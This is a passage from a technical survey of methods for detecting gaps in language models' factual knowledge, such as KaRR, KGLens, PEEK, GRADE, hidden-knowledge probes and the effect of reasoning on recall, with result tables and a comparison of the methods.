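| Wollstonecraft, London | 0.4 | 0.001 | 1.25 and 500 | 25 |

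KaRR rejects Dublin, as intended, but accepts London. This is because mentioning a birthplace makes any large city much more likely, so the second ratio is large enough to offset the tiny first one. A tester worried about common answers should therefore look at the two ratios separately.

Dong and colleagues applied KaRR to 20 models and 10,691 facts in 600 relations. The share of facts that counted as known ranged from 3.2% for T5-large to 23.1% for OPT 175B. It was 13.9% for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, but 8.2% for Alpaca and 19.5% for Vicuna, which are both tuned versions of LLaMA. A threshold that suits GPT-2 XL may not suit all of these models, so small differences between them mean little.

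They also compared KaRR with human judgement. Annotators wrote 4,140 prompts for 410 facts, and other annotators rated GPT-2 XL's answers. They measured agreement with these ratings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.43 for KaRR, 0.32 for the object's average probability over several prompts, and 0.17 for checking whether the top answer was correct.

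In another test, they replaced the correct objects of real facts with wrong ones that GPT-2 XL favours when the template has no subject. The last column below is calculated from the difference they report between the two rates.

| Rule for counting a fact as known | False facts accepted | Real facts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Object is the top answer | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Object is in the top ten | 64.3% | 17.0% |
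| Average probability above 0.13 | 0% | 7.5% |
| KaRR above 22 | 1.9% | 16.9% |

Checking the top ten answers, as some early studies did, accepted far more false facts than real ones. KaRR did much better, but the plain average probability accepted no false facts. KaRR accepted over twice as many real facts as the average probability did, though a lower threshold for the average probability might have narrowed that gap. KaRR needs many prompts for each fact, which is a serious drawback on a large graph.

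### Guesses from a name

Neither ratio distinguishes knowledge of a fact from a guess based on the subject's name. A model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in ___" with "Sweden" because it has learned about the author or because the name sounds Swedish. Without the name, the model can use neither the knowledge nor the clue, so the gain is large in either case.

In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) looked for such shortcuts in 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL gets right. Researchers had often used these facts to study how models recall facts. The team judged that 510 of the answers probably relied on a shortcut, such as the sound of a name or a word shared by the subject and the object. In a separate check, they found 365 facts that the model was unlikely to have memorised because the subjects were so obscure.

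Saynova and colleagues then wrote prompts about invented people. The models can't have learned where these people were born, but they often answered consistently anyway, so agreement across wordings doesn't rule out a guess. The researchers treated a prediction as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five wordings, and they collected such predictions for 1,868 invented facts from GPT-2 XL and 1,960 from Llama 2 7B.

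Invented names also give the tester a better baseline. If the model assigns "Sweden" the same probability for a made-up person with a Swedish name as it does for Lindgren, the score is no evidence that the model has learned her country of birth. If the probability is much higher for Lindgren, the name alone can't explain the difference.

### How common are confident errors?

*Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines a delusion as an error in which the model's confidence is higher than its average confidence in correct answers. The table shows the paper's results on TriviaQA, with confidence measured by the probability of the generated answer.

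| Model | Wrong answers | Share of wrong answers that are confident | Confident errors among all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.8% | 25.5% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.4% | 32.2% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.8% | 20.8% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 24.7% | 23.4% | 5.8% |

The larger models made fewer confident errors, but mostly because they made fewer errors overall. A slightly higher share of their errors were confident.

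The self-information of the recorded object reveals these errors, as in the earlier Canberra example, but confidence and entropy do not. Pezeshkpour (2023), in *Measuring and Modifying Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, points out that entropy stays the same when two answers swap probabilities. He instead proposes adding the fact to the prompt and measuring how much the whole distribution changes. If Sydney falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and Canberra rises from 0.1 to 0.9, entropy doesn't change, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, is 2.5 bits. Like self-information, this test requires the tester to have the answer already.

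A model is sometimes confidently wrong about a fact that it can give correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six. They then put a short text before each question, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and kept the questions that the model now got wrong. For each model, they chose the confidence threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors still had confidence above that threshold.

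Instruction tuning made this worse. About 20% of Mistral 7B's errors had a confidence of 0.5 or more, while about 20% of the tuned version's errors had 0.9 or more. Confident errors also recurred more often than chance would predict. For Mistral on TriviaQA, the sets of confident errors under two different introductions overlapped by 28%, compared with 5% for randomly chosen errors.

One of the two introductions contained deliberate spelling mistakes and told the model that a low mark was enough. *HACK*, a follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), suggests that the result doesn't depend on such misleading prompts. Given a new prompt, models wrongly answered between 3% and 14% of the facts they had always answered correctly before, even when the prompt only asked for accuracy. After one prompt of this kind, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar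 bear to the Arctic fox.

These facts are prompt-sensitive, so they are not factual gaps, and teaching them to the model again may not be the best remedy. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* leaves out facts that the model never gives correctly, so its figures don't show how often a model answers confidently despite a real gap. The figures from Xu and colleagues include both kinds of error without separating them.

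### Errors that follow from what the model has learned

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) show which errors confidence does not reveal. They gave 12,293 fill-in-the-blank prompts, made from Wikidata triples, to Llama 3 8B. For every wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the prompt's subject inside the model and measured how much the output changed. They called the error "associated" if the output changed more than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise.

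An associated error uses something the model has learned about the subject. A model might answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because the two names often occur together. An unassociated error has little to do with the subject, as when a model says an unknown woman was born in Portland.

| Llama 3 8B | Number | AUROC of answer probability against correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | – |
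| Associated errors | 1,406 | 0.49 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 0.86 |

Probability separates unassociated errors from correct answers quite well, but it does no better than chance on associated errors, which make up one in six of all errors. Weighting the two results by the number of errors gives a respectable AUROC of about 0.80, which obscures the poor result on associated errors. Results were similar for a Mistral model, with an AUROC of 0.46 on associated errors and 0.89 on unassociated ones.

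Removing the relation from the prompt might expose the associated errors, since Chicago would remain likely in many other sentences about Obama. Removing the subject wouldn't expose them, because mentioning Obama does make Chicago more likely.

### Where confident errors come from

One cause of confident errors is repetition of the same falsehood in the training data. Xu and colleagues trained models on facts about fictional entities and mixed in wrong answers. Confident errors became common much faster when the wrong answers agreed with each other than when they varied. A likely explanation is that consistent errors concentrate probability on one wrong answer instead of spreading it across many.

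Correct training data can also cause confident errors. In the same experiments, each confident error had on average 27 training examples with a similar question and the same answer. That answer was correct for those examples, but the model seems to have applied it to a different question. When Xu and colleagues removed the most similar examples and retrained the model, confident errors fell from 0.7% to 0.1% of all answers.

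Another likely cause is that models favor better-known names. *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. It measured an entity's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it. About 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers were more popular than the correct ones, and 20% to 40% appeared alongside the subject in Wikipedia articles more often than the correct ones did.

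The pattern was strongest for birthplaces, where ChatGPT was least accurate and kept naming a few well-known cities. It was much weaker for films, where the wrong directors ChatGPT named were typically more obscure than the right ones, with a median of 5 language editions against 21. Ni and colleagues stress that their results are correlations and don't prove that popularity causes the errors.

Famous namesakes, such as the two Ronaldos, probably have a similar effect, because the model's associations are stronger for the better-known person.

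Training text also goes out of date. If an official leaves after ten years in office, the articles naming the old office-holder may outnumber those naming the new one for a long time. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight models 150 invented facts and then trained them on new versions with different answers. The models switched to the new answers when asked an open question, but when asked to check a statement, they often accepted both the old and the new one. This was a favourable case, since the later training contained only the new versions. Ordinary training text mixes old and new, so the old answer could well stay on top. (An outdated graph entry causes the opposite problem.)

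### Popularity, confidence and accuracy

Models generally do better on well-known subjects. Cheang and colleagues divided subjects into three groups by the number of visits to each subject's Wikipedia page.

| Llama 3 8B | Least popular subjects | Most popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 5% | 52% |
| Associated errors | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated errors | 94% | 34% |

Low confidence is a good guide to errors on obscure subjects because only about 1% of those errors are associated errors, which answer probability can't detect. On the most popular subjects, 29% of errors (14 of 48) are associated errors.

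A famous subject makes a correct answer more likely, but a model can assign more probability to a famous answer whether or not it is correct. In multiple-choice tests described in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), accuracy fell from 45% when models chose obscure options to 3% when they chose famous ones, but average confidence barely changed, staying between 0.54 and 0.59. An accuracy of 3% is far below blind guessing, so the famous options must nearly always have been wrong, and the drop would be smaller with ordinary questions.

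How often the subject and the chosen answer occur together is more informative. Ni and colleagues found that correct pairs usually appear together in many more Wikipedia articles than wrong pairs do. Adding this count to the model's confidence raised AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877, while recalibrating the confidence alone left it unchanged. A tester could use the count to choose which confident answers to check.

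Popularity doesn't matter equally for every model. In a test in *Beyond Questions* (2026), Llama 4 Scout had recall between 6% and 8% and precision between 51% and 54% at all three levels of popularity.

### When is it useful to find rare entities?

A search for low confidence will tend to return rare entities, because models make more errors on them and most entities in a graph are rare. In the Wikidata sample used for *Beyond Questions*, 62% of entities had fewer than 20 statements and only 5% had 50 or more. If the error rates from Cheang and colleagues applied to these groups, with one fact tested per entity, there would be about 25 errors on rare entities for every error on a famous one. *TailNLG* (2026) also found higher perplexity (more bits per token) for entities with few Wikidata statements, though unusual names may account for some of the extra bits.

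This is helpful when users need facts about rare entities. A model that supports specialists in rare diseases should be taught about those diseases, and ordinary training text may contain little about them. Errors on such subjects are also more likely to be real gaps. For confident errors, Huang and colleagues measured where the first token of the correct answer ranked among the model's possible next tokens. On PopQA, which asks about obscure entities, the median rank was 42 for Mistral 7B and 16 for Qwen3 8B. On TriviaQA, which asks about better-known ones, fewer than 8.3% of the correct answers were outside the top 100. A correct answer near the top suggests that the model has stored the fact but fails to retrieve it.

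For a general assistant, a list of rare entities is less useful, because the harm from a gap depends on how often people ask about it. Suppose a model gets an obscure fact wrong 95% of the time and a famous one wrong 10% of the time. If users ask about the obscure fact once a month and the famous one a thousand times a month, the model will give about one wrong answer a month on the obscure fact and a hundred on the famous one. Ranking gaps by confidence alone would still put the obscure fact first.

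A tester can correct for this by weighting each suspected gap by how often people look up the subject, using Wikipedia page views as a rough guide. Alternatively, the tester can divide the graph into popularity bands and take the highest-scoring facts from each. In the most popular band, the tester should also compare the model's confident answers with the recorded objects, because associated errors are most common there.

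## What do other ways of finding gaps add?

The graph holds an answer for every triple, so the simplest way to find errors is to ask the model about each triple and check its reply against that answer. This catches confident errors on both popular and obscure subjects, and it works with any model that returns text.

For short answers, asking the model a question takes about as much compute as calculating self-information. Calculating self-information takes one run of the model over the prompt and the recorded object. Asking takes one step for each token the model generates, plus a check on whether the reply names the right entity. Comparing the reply with a list of the entity's names is enough in many cases, but free-form replies often need a second language model as a judge.

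However, marking an answer right or wrong gives less information than measuring the model's confidence. A mark carries at most one bit, and only 0.47 bits on average if the model gets 90% of a relation's facts right. If the model gives the recorded object a probability of 0.01, one scoring run shows this, whereas a tester who samples 100 answers has a 37% chance of never seeing the object.

The two methods also fail in different ways. When answers are marked, a model is correct if it names any of a compound's 64 foods, so the log₂ *k* limit doesn't apply, but one right answer is no evidence that the model has learned the other 63. Marking goes wrong when the model makes a lucky guess, declines to answer or uses a name the judge doesn't recognise. Errors in the graph and badly worded questions make both methods less reliable.

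Models usually generate text by taking the most probable token at each step, which doesn't always produce the most probable whole answer. In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues found that this matters little in practice. Across three models, answers generated this way were right 21.2% of the time, while the most probable of 1,000 sampled answers was right 22.3% of the time.

A tester who only wants a list of errors can ask the model questions and mark its answers right or wrong. Self-information is useful when there are more errors than the training budget covers, because it can rank them. It also shows progress before the answer changes. If training raises the correct object's probability from 0.001 to 0.1, self-information falls from 10 to 3.3 bits, but the model's answer may still be wrong.

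### Asking more questions where the model fails

KGLens, Zheng and colleagues' system, grades answers but tests some triples more often than others. It chooses which to test using a version of Thompson sampling, a standard way to divide trials between options that already look promising and options that have had few trials.

1. Give each triple a beta distribution, which describes how likely each possible error rate is. At the start, all error rates are equally likely.
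2. Draw an error rate at random from each triple's distribution and select the triples with the highest draws.
3. Have GPT-4 write a question for each selected triple, ask the model under test and mark its answers.
4. Update the distributions of these triples and their neighbours, then repeat until the results settle.

Two numbers, both starting at 1, define each distribution. Wrong answers add to the first and right answers add to the second. The expected error rate is the first number divided by their sum, so it starts at 0.5 for an untested triple and is 3/5, or 0.6, after two wrong answers and one right. Results from neighbouring triples also count, so an untested triple next to three failures has an expected error rate of 4/5, or 0.8, and the search will probably test it soon.

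A neighbour's failure counts as much as the triple's own, which can hide facts the model gets right. A triple that the model gets right once, but which has 20 failures among its neighbours, has an expected error rate of 21/23, or 0.91.

Zheng and colleagues tested KGLens on a basketball graph with about 2,700 triples. They estimated the true error rates by asking about every triple 20 times, then measured how accurately each search method estimated the rates of the hardest triples. KGLens was as accurate as 4.5 full passes through the graph but used 65% as many questions, or about three per triple. That is a useful reduction, but at that rate a graph of millions of triples would still take millions of questions to search.

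In the main tests, KGLens gave each model 3,840 questions per graph. Two of the three graphs had more than 7,800 usable triples, so more than half of the triples in each went untested. GPT-4 was right more often than not on 79.7% of the triples it was tested on, and GPT-3.5 on 62.2%. These figures probably understate accuracy on the whole graph because the search favours facts that the models get wrong.

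Refusals counted as errors, and GPT-3.5 often declined to answer when it lacked confidence. On yes-or-no questions about basketball, it scored slightly below Babbage-002, a much weaker model that was close to guessing. Someone choosing training data should separate refusals from false answers, since a refusal may indicate a gap but doesn't show a misconception.

### Do neighbouring facts fail together?

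In *Knowledge Homophily in Large Language Models*, Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption behind KGLens's updates on five models and five graphs. They asked each model to label true statements made from triples as True or False. An entity's score is the share of its triples whose statements the model labels True. Its similarity to its neighbours is one minus the average absolute difference between its score and theirs, so an entity at 0.8 with neighbours at 0.6 and 0.9 has a similarity of 0.85.

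Similarity peaked at about 0.8, and real neighbours were more alike than randomly chosen entities on every graph. This is partly because the triple that links two neighbours counts towards both scores. If each entity has only two triples, half of each score depends on the same reply. A bigger weakness is that the test uses only true statements, so a model that always replied "True" would get a perfect score.

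In an earlier paper, *A Graph Perspective to Probe Structural Patterns of Knowledge* (2025), the same group found that entities with more triples tend to have higher scores, although the trend was weak on T-REx. This fits the suspicion that SENATOR finds poorly known entities by accident, because it favors entities with few triples.

Both papers use a graph neural network, which combines information from linked entities, to predict scores for entities the language model hasn't been tested on. The network's average error was about 0.15 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the later paper, Sahu and colleagues used these predictions to choose training facts. They tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 800 triples, chose 3,200 more about entities with low predicted scores, and fine-tuned the models on all 4,000. The table shows averages across both models and the five graphs.

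| Method of choosing triples | Chosen triples that the model rejected | Other facts accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 49.9% |
| Random | 54.4% | 60.5% |
| Prediction without neighbours | 57.4% | 65.6% |
| Prediction with neighbours | 61.2% | 67.7% |

SENATOR's evaluation lacks this comparison with random choice. Targeting helped by about seven points here, but most of the advantage was present without the neighbours. The facts in the last column were also not in the training data, so the models may have become more likely to reply "True" instead of learning them. Training can also make a model less likely to reply "True". On a graph of drugs and diseases, training on random triples lowered Mistral's acceptance rate from 55.3% to 41.3%.

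Asking the model directly would find more gaps of this kind. If the model rejects 54.4% of random triples, a tester needs about 7,400 one-word replies to collect 4,000 rejected triples. The network's selection contained only about 2,450 rejected triples. Prediction is more useful when a very large graph or an expensive model makes it impractical to ask thousands of extra questions.

### Predicting what a model knows from embeddings

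*Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings* (Sharma, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes PEEK, a similar shortcut that needs no graph structure. An embedding model turns each fact into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar sentences get similar embeddings. The tester asks the language model about a sample of facts and trains one linear layer to predict its replies from the embeddings. The layer can then predict its replies to the remaining facts without running the language model.

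The table shows AUROC for predicting whether a model will accept a true statement, with the best embedding model for each case.

| Graph | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBP-100k | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| YAGO310 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.65 |

PEEK worked well on DBP-100k but much less well on YAGO310, and it failed on the larger Llama 3.3 70B. Choosing the best of several embedding models after the test also makes the results look a little better than a user should expect.

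The paper's headline accuracy of about 90% is harder to interpret. For GPT-4o mini on DBP-100k, three embedding models have the same accuracy, 90.42%, although their AUROC ranges from 0.72 to 0.82. This would happen if all three always predicted the same reply. Their accuracy would then be the share of facts with that reply, and the reported baseline of 66.67% for always choosing the more common reply would be too low.

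Even a good predictor learns only general patterns, such as which relations or subject areas a model has trouble with. It can miss a single error about a famous person if the model accepts most similar facts.

### Telling the model the fact

Pezeshkpour compares a model's predictions before and after it receives a fact. A small change suggests that the model had already learned the fact. This comparison also works when fine-tuning supplies the fact. KaRR, too, compares probabilities under different prompts, but it removes information instead of adding it.

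To test the measure, he taught facts to BERT and T5, another early language model, using sentences with more and more words missing. A model should learn more from "John is married to Niki" than from "William Sophia". He then checked how often each measure gave a higher knowledge score to the better-taught fact in a pair.

| Measure | BERT | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the correct object | 51.6% | 30.9% |
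| Change in entropy | 72.2% | 66.4% |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 74.5% | 67.8% |

In this test, the divergence did clearly better than ranks, which are whole numbers and often tie. The test didn't include the object's own probability, so it doesn't show that the divergence is better than self-information.

The two are closely related. Let *P* be the model's probabilities before it receives the fact and *Q* its probabilities afterwards. Pezeshkpour uses KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*Q*). With *P* and *Q* swapped, the result would equal the recorded object's original self-information if the model became certain of that object after reading the fact.

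The divergence, in the direction he chose, depends heavily on how faithfully the model copies the fact from the prompt. Suppose a model gives Canberra 0.1 and Sydney 0.9, so that Canberra's self-information is 3.3 bits. If the prompt then states the answer and Canberra rises to 0.99, the divergence is 5.5 bits. If Canberra rises to 0.999, the divergence is 8.5 bits, even though the model knew just as much beforehand.

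Pezeshkpour also compared facts that InstructGPT got right with those it got wrong in short texts about well-known entities. For places of birth, the average divergence was 1.3 when InstructGPT was right and 2.5 when it was wrong. For capitals, it was about 1.7 in both cases, so the measure doesn't predict errors equally well for every relation.

LaMer, the method in *Diagnosing and Remedying Knowledge Deficiencies in LLMs via Label-free Curricular Meaningful Learning*, uses the same divergence, which the paper calls relative entropy, but doesn't need correct answers. It takes a multiple-choice question, retrieves four related statements from a collection of general facts, and adds them to the prompt one at a time. If a statement changes the probabilities of the options by more than a threshold, LaMer counts that statement as a gap in the model's knowledge. It then writes one to four training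 examples for each gap, more for larger changes.

The method doesn't use the right answers, so it also counts statements that move the model towards a wrong option. Such a change may show that the model is easily misled, but it is weak evidence of a missing fact. A model that already answers correctly can get the same score from a distracting sentence as another model gets from learning something new.

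The table gives average scores on seven reasoning and language tests, in percent. "Random" means training examples based on randomly chosen statements.

| Model | No training | Random | LaMer, one example each | Full LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.6 | 52.5 | 52.7 | 56.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 63.3 | 65.3 | 63.8 | 66.1 |
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 33.1 | 32.6 | 31.5 | 34.1 |

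Full LaMer beat random choice for every model, by 0.8 to 3.6 points. The version with one example per deficiency, which used 40% as much data, beat random choice only for Mistral, and Llama 3 and Gemma did worse with it than with no training. This weakens the claim that LaMer needs less than half the data. The full version's advantage may also come partly from training on the smallest deficiencies first.

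### Signals from inside the model

If a model's weights are public, a tester can examine the calculations that lead to an answer. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) ask a model whether it can answer a question accurately. They then read the probability of "Yes" at several token positions and at every layer, or stage, of the network's calculation. Their score, Internal Confidence, is a weighted average of these probabilities that gives the most weight to the last layer and the last token. Computing it doesn't require training or generating an answer.

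On TriviaQA, Internal Confidence had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.72 across three models, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 for perplexity, a probability baseline that doesn't use an answer. Baselines that use the answer's probability are stronger. On a set of school mathematics problems, the probability of the whole answer reached 0.685 and Internal Confidence 0.668, but Internal Confidence took 0.3 seconds per question, compared with 25 for the answer's probability. Most of that time saving disappears for cloze prompts, because scoring a short object also takes only one run of the model.

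*GRADE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients instead. A gradient shows how to change each weight in the network to reduce an error measure fastest. GRADE estimates how many independent directions each layer's gradient covers and divides this by the same estimate for the layer's internal activity. The estimate is the stable rank, which in its simplest form is the sum of the directions' strengths divided by the largest strength. For example, strengths of 4, 2 and 2 give a stable rank of 2, and three equal strengths give 3. A small probe then learns from labelled questions which patterns across the layers go with right answers.

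One version works before the model answers, and another works on the finished answer. The table compares their AUROC on TriviaQA with that of three alternatives, including Align-P, an earlier probe trained on internal activity.

| Method | Trained on labelled questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the answer's tokens | No | 0.691 | 0.649 | 0.655 |
| Internal Confidence | No | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.698 |
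| Align-P | Yes | 0.855 | 0.833 | 0.799 |
| GRADE, before the answer | Yes | 0.895 | 0.862 | 0.932 |
| GRADE, after the answer | Yes | 0.774 | 0.776 | 0.818 |

Training explains much of the difference, since all the trained methods beat all the untrained ones. A knowledge graph makes training easy, because its triples provide the labels. But the probe needs labels from questions similar to the ones it will be used on. The version of GRADE that runs before the model answers lost much of its accuracy when trained on one set of trivia questions and tested on another.

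Wang, Liang and colleagues interpret the ratio as the share of required knowledge in the knowledge that a question activates. Their evidence for this interpretation is weaker than their evidence that GRADE predicts errors. The gradient comes from the model's uncertainty about the next token or from the answer the model gave, depending on the version. Neither version uses the correct answer, so the gradient can't measure how far the model is from it. The ratios for answerable and unanswerable questions also overlapped, and only their pattern across layers separated the two groups well.

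### Facts that a model holds but doesn't state

A model may store a fact and still almost never produce it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues pair correct answers to a question with incorrect ones and measure the model's knowledge by the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher, much like AUROC. They call knowledge hidden if a score based on the model's internal activity ranks more of these pairs correctly than any score based on its output probabilities.

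They tested about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, added the recorded answer if it was missing, and scored all the candidates with a linear probe. For all three models, the probe ranked correct answers above incorrect ones more often than any output-based score did. Its relative lead over the best of those scores averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B.

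For example, Gemma gave BMW a probability of 0.761 as the maker of the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58. "Volvo" had a probability of 0.012 (6.4 bits), and the recorded answer, "Volvo Buses", had almost zero. The probe ranked both Volvo answers above all the wrong ones.

For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the recorded answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. A search based on self-information would rank these facts among the worst gaps.

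Whether these facts are gaps depends on what counts as knowledge. Ranking answers to the same question is better evidence of knowledge than sorting unrelated statements into true and false, because general uncertainty about the question affects all its answers equally. But a probe might also learn surface clues, such as the word shared by "Volvo B58" and "Volvo Buses". The study also used only one wording per question, so another wording might have drawn out some of the answers. If no wording did, the fact would be a factual gap by the definition used here, even though the model could recognise the answer.

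A simpler score also recovers some hidden knowledge. In every test, the probability of "True", one of the scores tested on MACE, ranked pairs better than the probability of generating the answer. Computing this score requires output probabilities but no access to the model's internal activity.

### Models that don't expose their probabilities

Calculating self-information requires token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. For example, Anthropic lets programs written for OpenAI's interface run on its Claude models, but the Chinese version of its documentation, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the log probabilities field as always empty. According to the English version, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the interface silently ignores most unsupported settings, so a program could run without an error and return no scores.

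Whether OpenAI's API returns log probabilities depends on the model and its settings. A post on its developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message saying that reasoning models don't support them. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reports getting them from those two models with reasoning switched off, but not with a fixed output format. A third, *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, includes a working request for the 20 most probable tokens from GPT-4.1 nano. These posts don't establish whether models later than the GPT-5 series return log probabilities.

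According to a reply in the forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, the OpenAI-compatible interface for Google's Gemini doesn't yet support logprobs. Gemini's native interface might still support them.

A list of the 20 most likely tokens often gives only a lower limit on the recorded object's score. If the object isn't on the list and the twentieth token has a probability of 0.001, the object scores at least about 10 bits. For his own measure, Pezeshkpour combines the top tokens from before and after the model receives the fact, adds one token to represent all others, and spreads the missing probability evenly over the tokens absent from each list. This makes the calculation possible, but it can't recover the real probability of a rare object.

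A tester without access to probabilities can sample answers and count how often the recorded object appears. If it never appears in 100 answers, its probability is probably below 3%, a surprisal of more than about 5 bits. After 1,000 answers without it, the limit is 0.3%, or about 8.4 bits. Counting also combines different names for the same entity, provided the judge recognises them. The aggregation method tested on MACE also uses samples but needs their probabilities.

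For a large graph, marking with KGLens or predicting with PEEK takes less compute than drawing hundreds of answers per fact. Scoring the facts with an open-weight model takes even less, but it finds that model's gaps, which may differ from those of the model the tester cares about.

### Does reasoning recover missing facts?

With a cloze prompt, a model has to give the object immediately, whereas reasoning models write intermediate text first. Reasoning helps models recall even simple facts, though there seems to be little to reason about. Calderon and colleagues found that it recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but couldn't recall directly.

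In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models on two sets of questions, with reasoning switched on and off. They measured the share of questions each model answered correctly at least once in up to 100 attempts. Reasoning raised this share for every model on both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. The gain was no larger for complex questions than for simple ones, so breaking a question into steps doesn't explain it.

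Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation. When Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning was replaced with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length, its accuracy on a checked version of SimpleQA rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Most of the rest seems to come from recalling related facts. Giving the model a short list of facts from its own reasoning, with statements of the answer removed, recovered most of the gain even with reasoning off. But reasoning that contained invented facts was more likely to end in a wrong answer.

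A single-step cloze score therefore understates what many models can recall. The size of the error varies, and weaker models gained more from reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B already reasons, and *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that adding "think step-by-step" to its prompt raised recall by only 1.1 and 1.3 points on two sets of questions.

A tester can calculate self-information after the model reasons, but one sample of reasoning isn't enough. Once the model has written that the answer is Canberra, the next mention of Canberra will have a probability close to one. The object's real probability is an average over all the reasoning the model might produce. Suppose the object has a probability of 0.99 after six of ten samples and 0.01 after the other four. The average probability is 0.60, which gives a self-information of 0.7 bits. Averaging the ten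 self-information scores instead would give 2.7 bits.

Reasoning also changes what the test measures, since a model can work out or guess a fact that it never stored. So Calderon and colleagues switched reasoning off when they tested whether models had encoded a fact. If the model will answer users without reasoning, the direct score is the relevant one. If it will normally reason first, a tester should retest the highest-scoring facts with reasoning before training the model on them.

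### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it needs | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-information | Recorded objects and token probabilities | Objects that the model is unlikely to produce | The reason for the low probability |
| Asking and marking | Recorded answers and a way to judge replies | Actual errors, including confident ones | Lucky guesses and near misses |
| KGLens | Recorded answers and repeated questions | Groups of related errors | Isolated errors among well-known facts |
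| Prediction from neighbours | True-or-false replies for part of the graph | Entities that the model probably knows badly | Errors on individual facts |
| PEEK | Replies for a sample of facts and an embedding model | Kinds of facts that the model tends to reject | Exceptions to the general pattern |
| Pezeshkpour's measure | The fact, and probabilities before and after the model receives it | Facts that change the model's predictions | Whether the model learned the fact or copied it |
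| LaMer | Multiple-choice questions, related text and option probabilities | Statements that change the model's choice | Whether the change is an improvement |
| Internal Confidence | Access to internal activity | Questions that the model rates as too hard | Errors on questions that it rates as easy |
| GRADE | Gradients and labelled questions | Questions that the model will probably get wrong | Errors on unfamiliar kinds of questions |
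| Probe for hidden knowledge | Internal activity, labelled answers and a list of candidates | Answers that the model can recognise but rarely gives | Whether another wording would produce the answer |
| Repeated sampling | Many replies per fact | The approximate probability of common answers | Differences between very unlikely answers |
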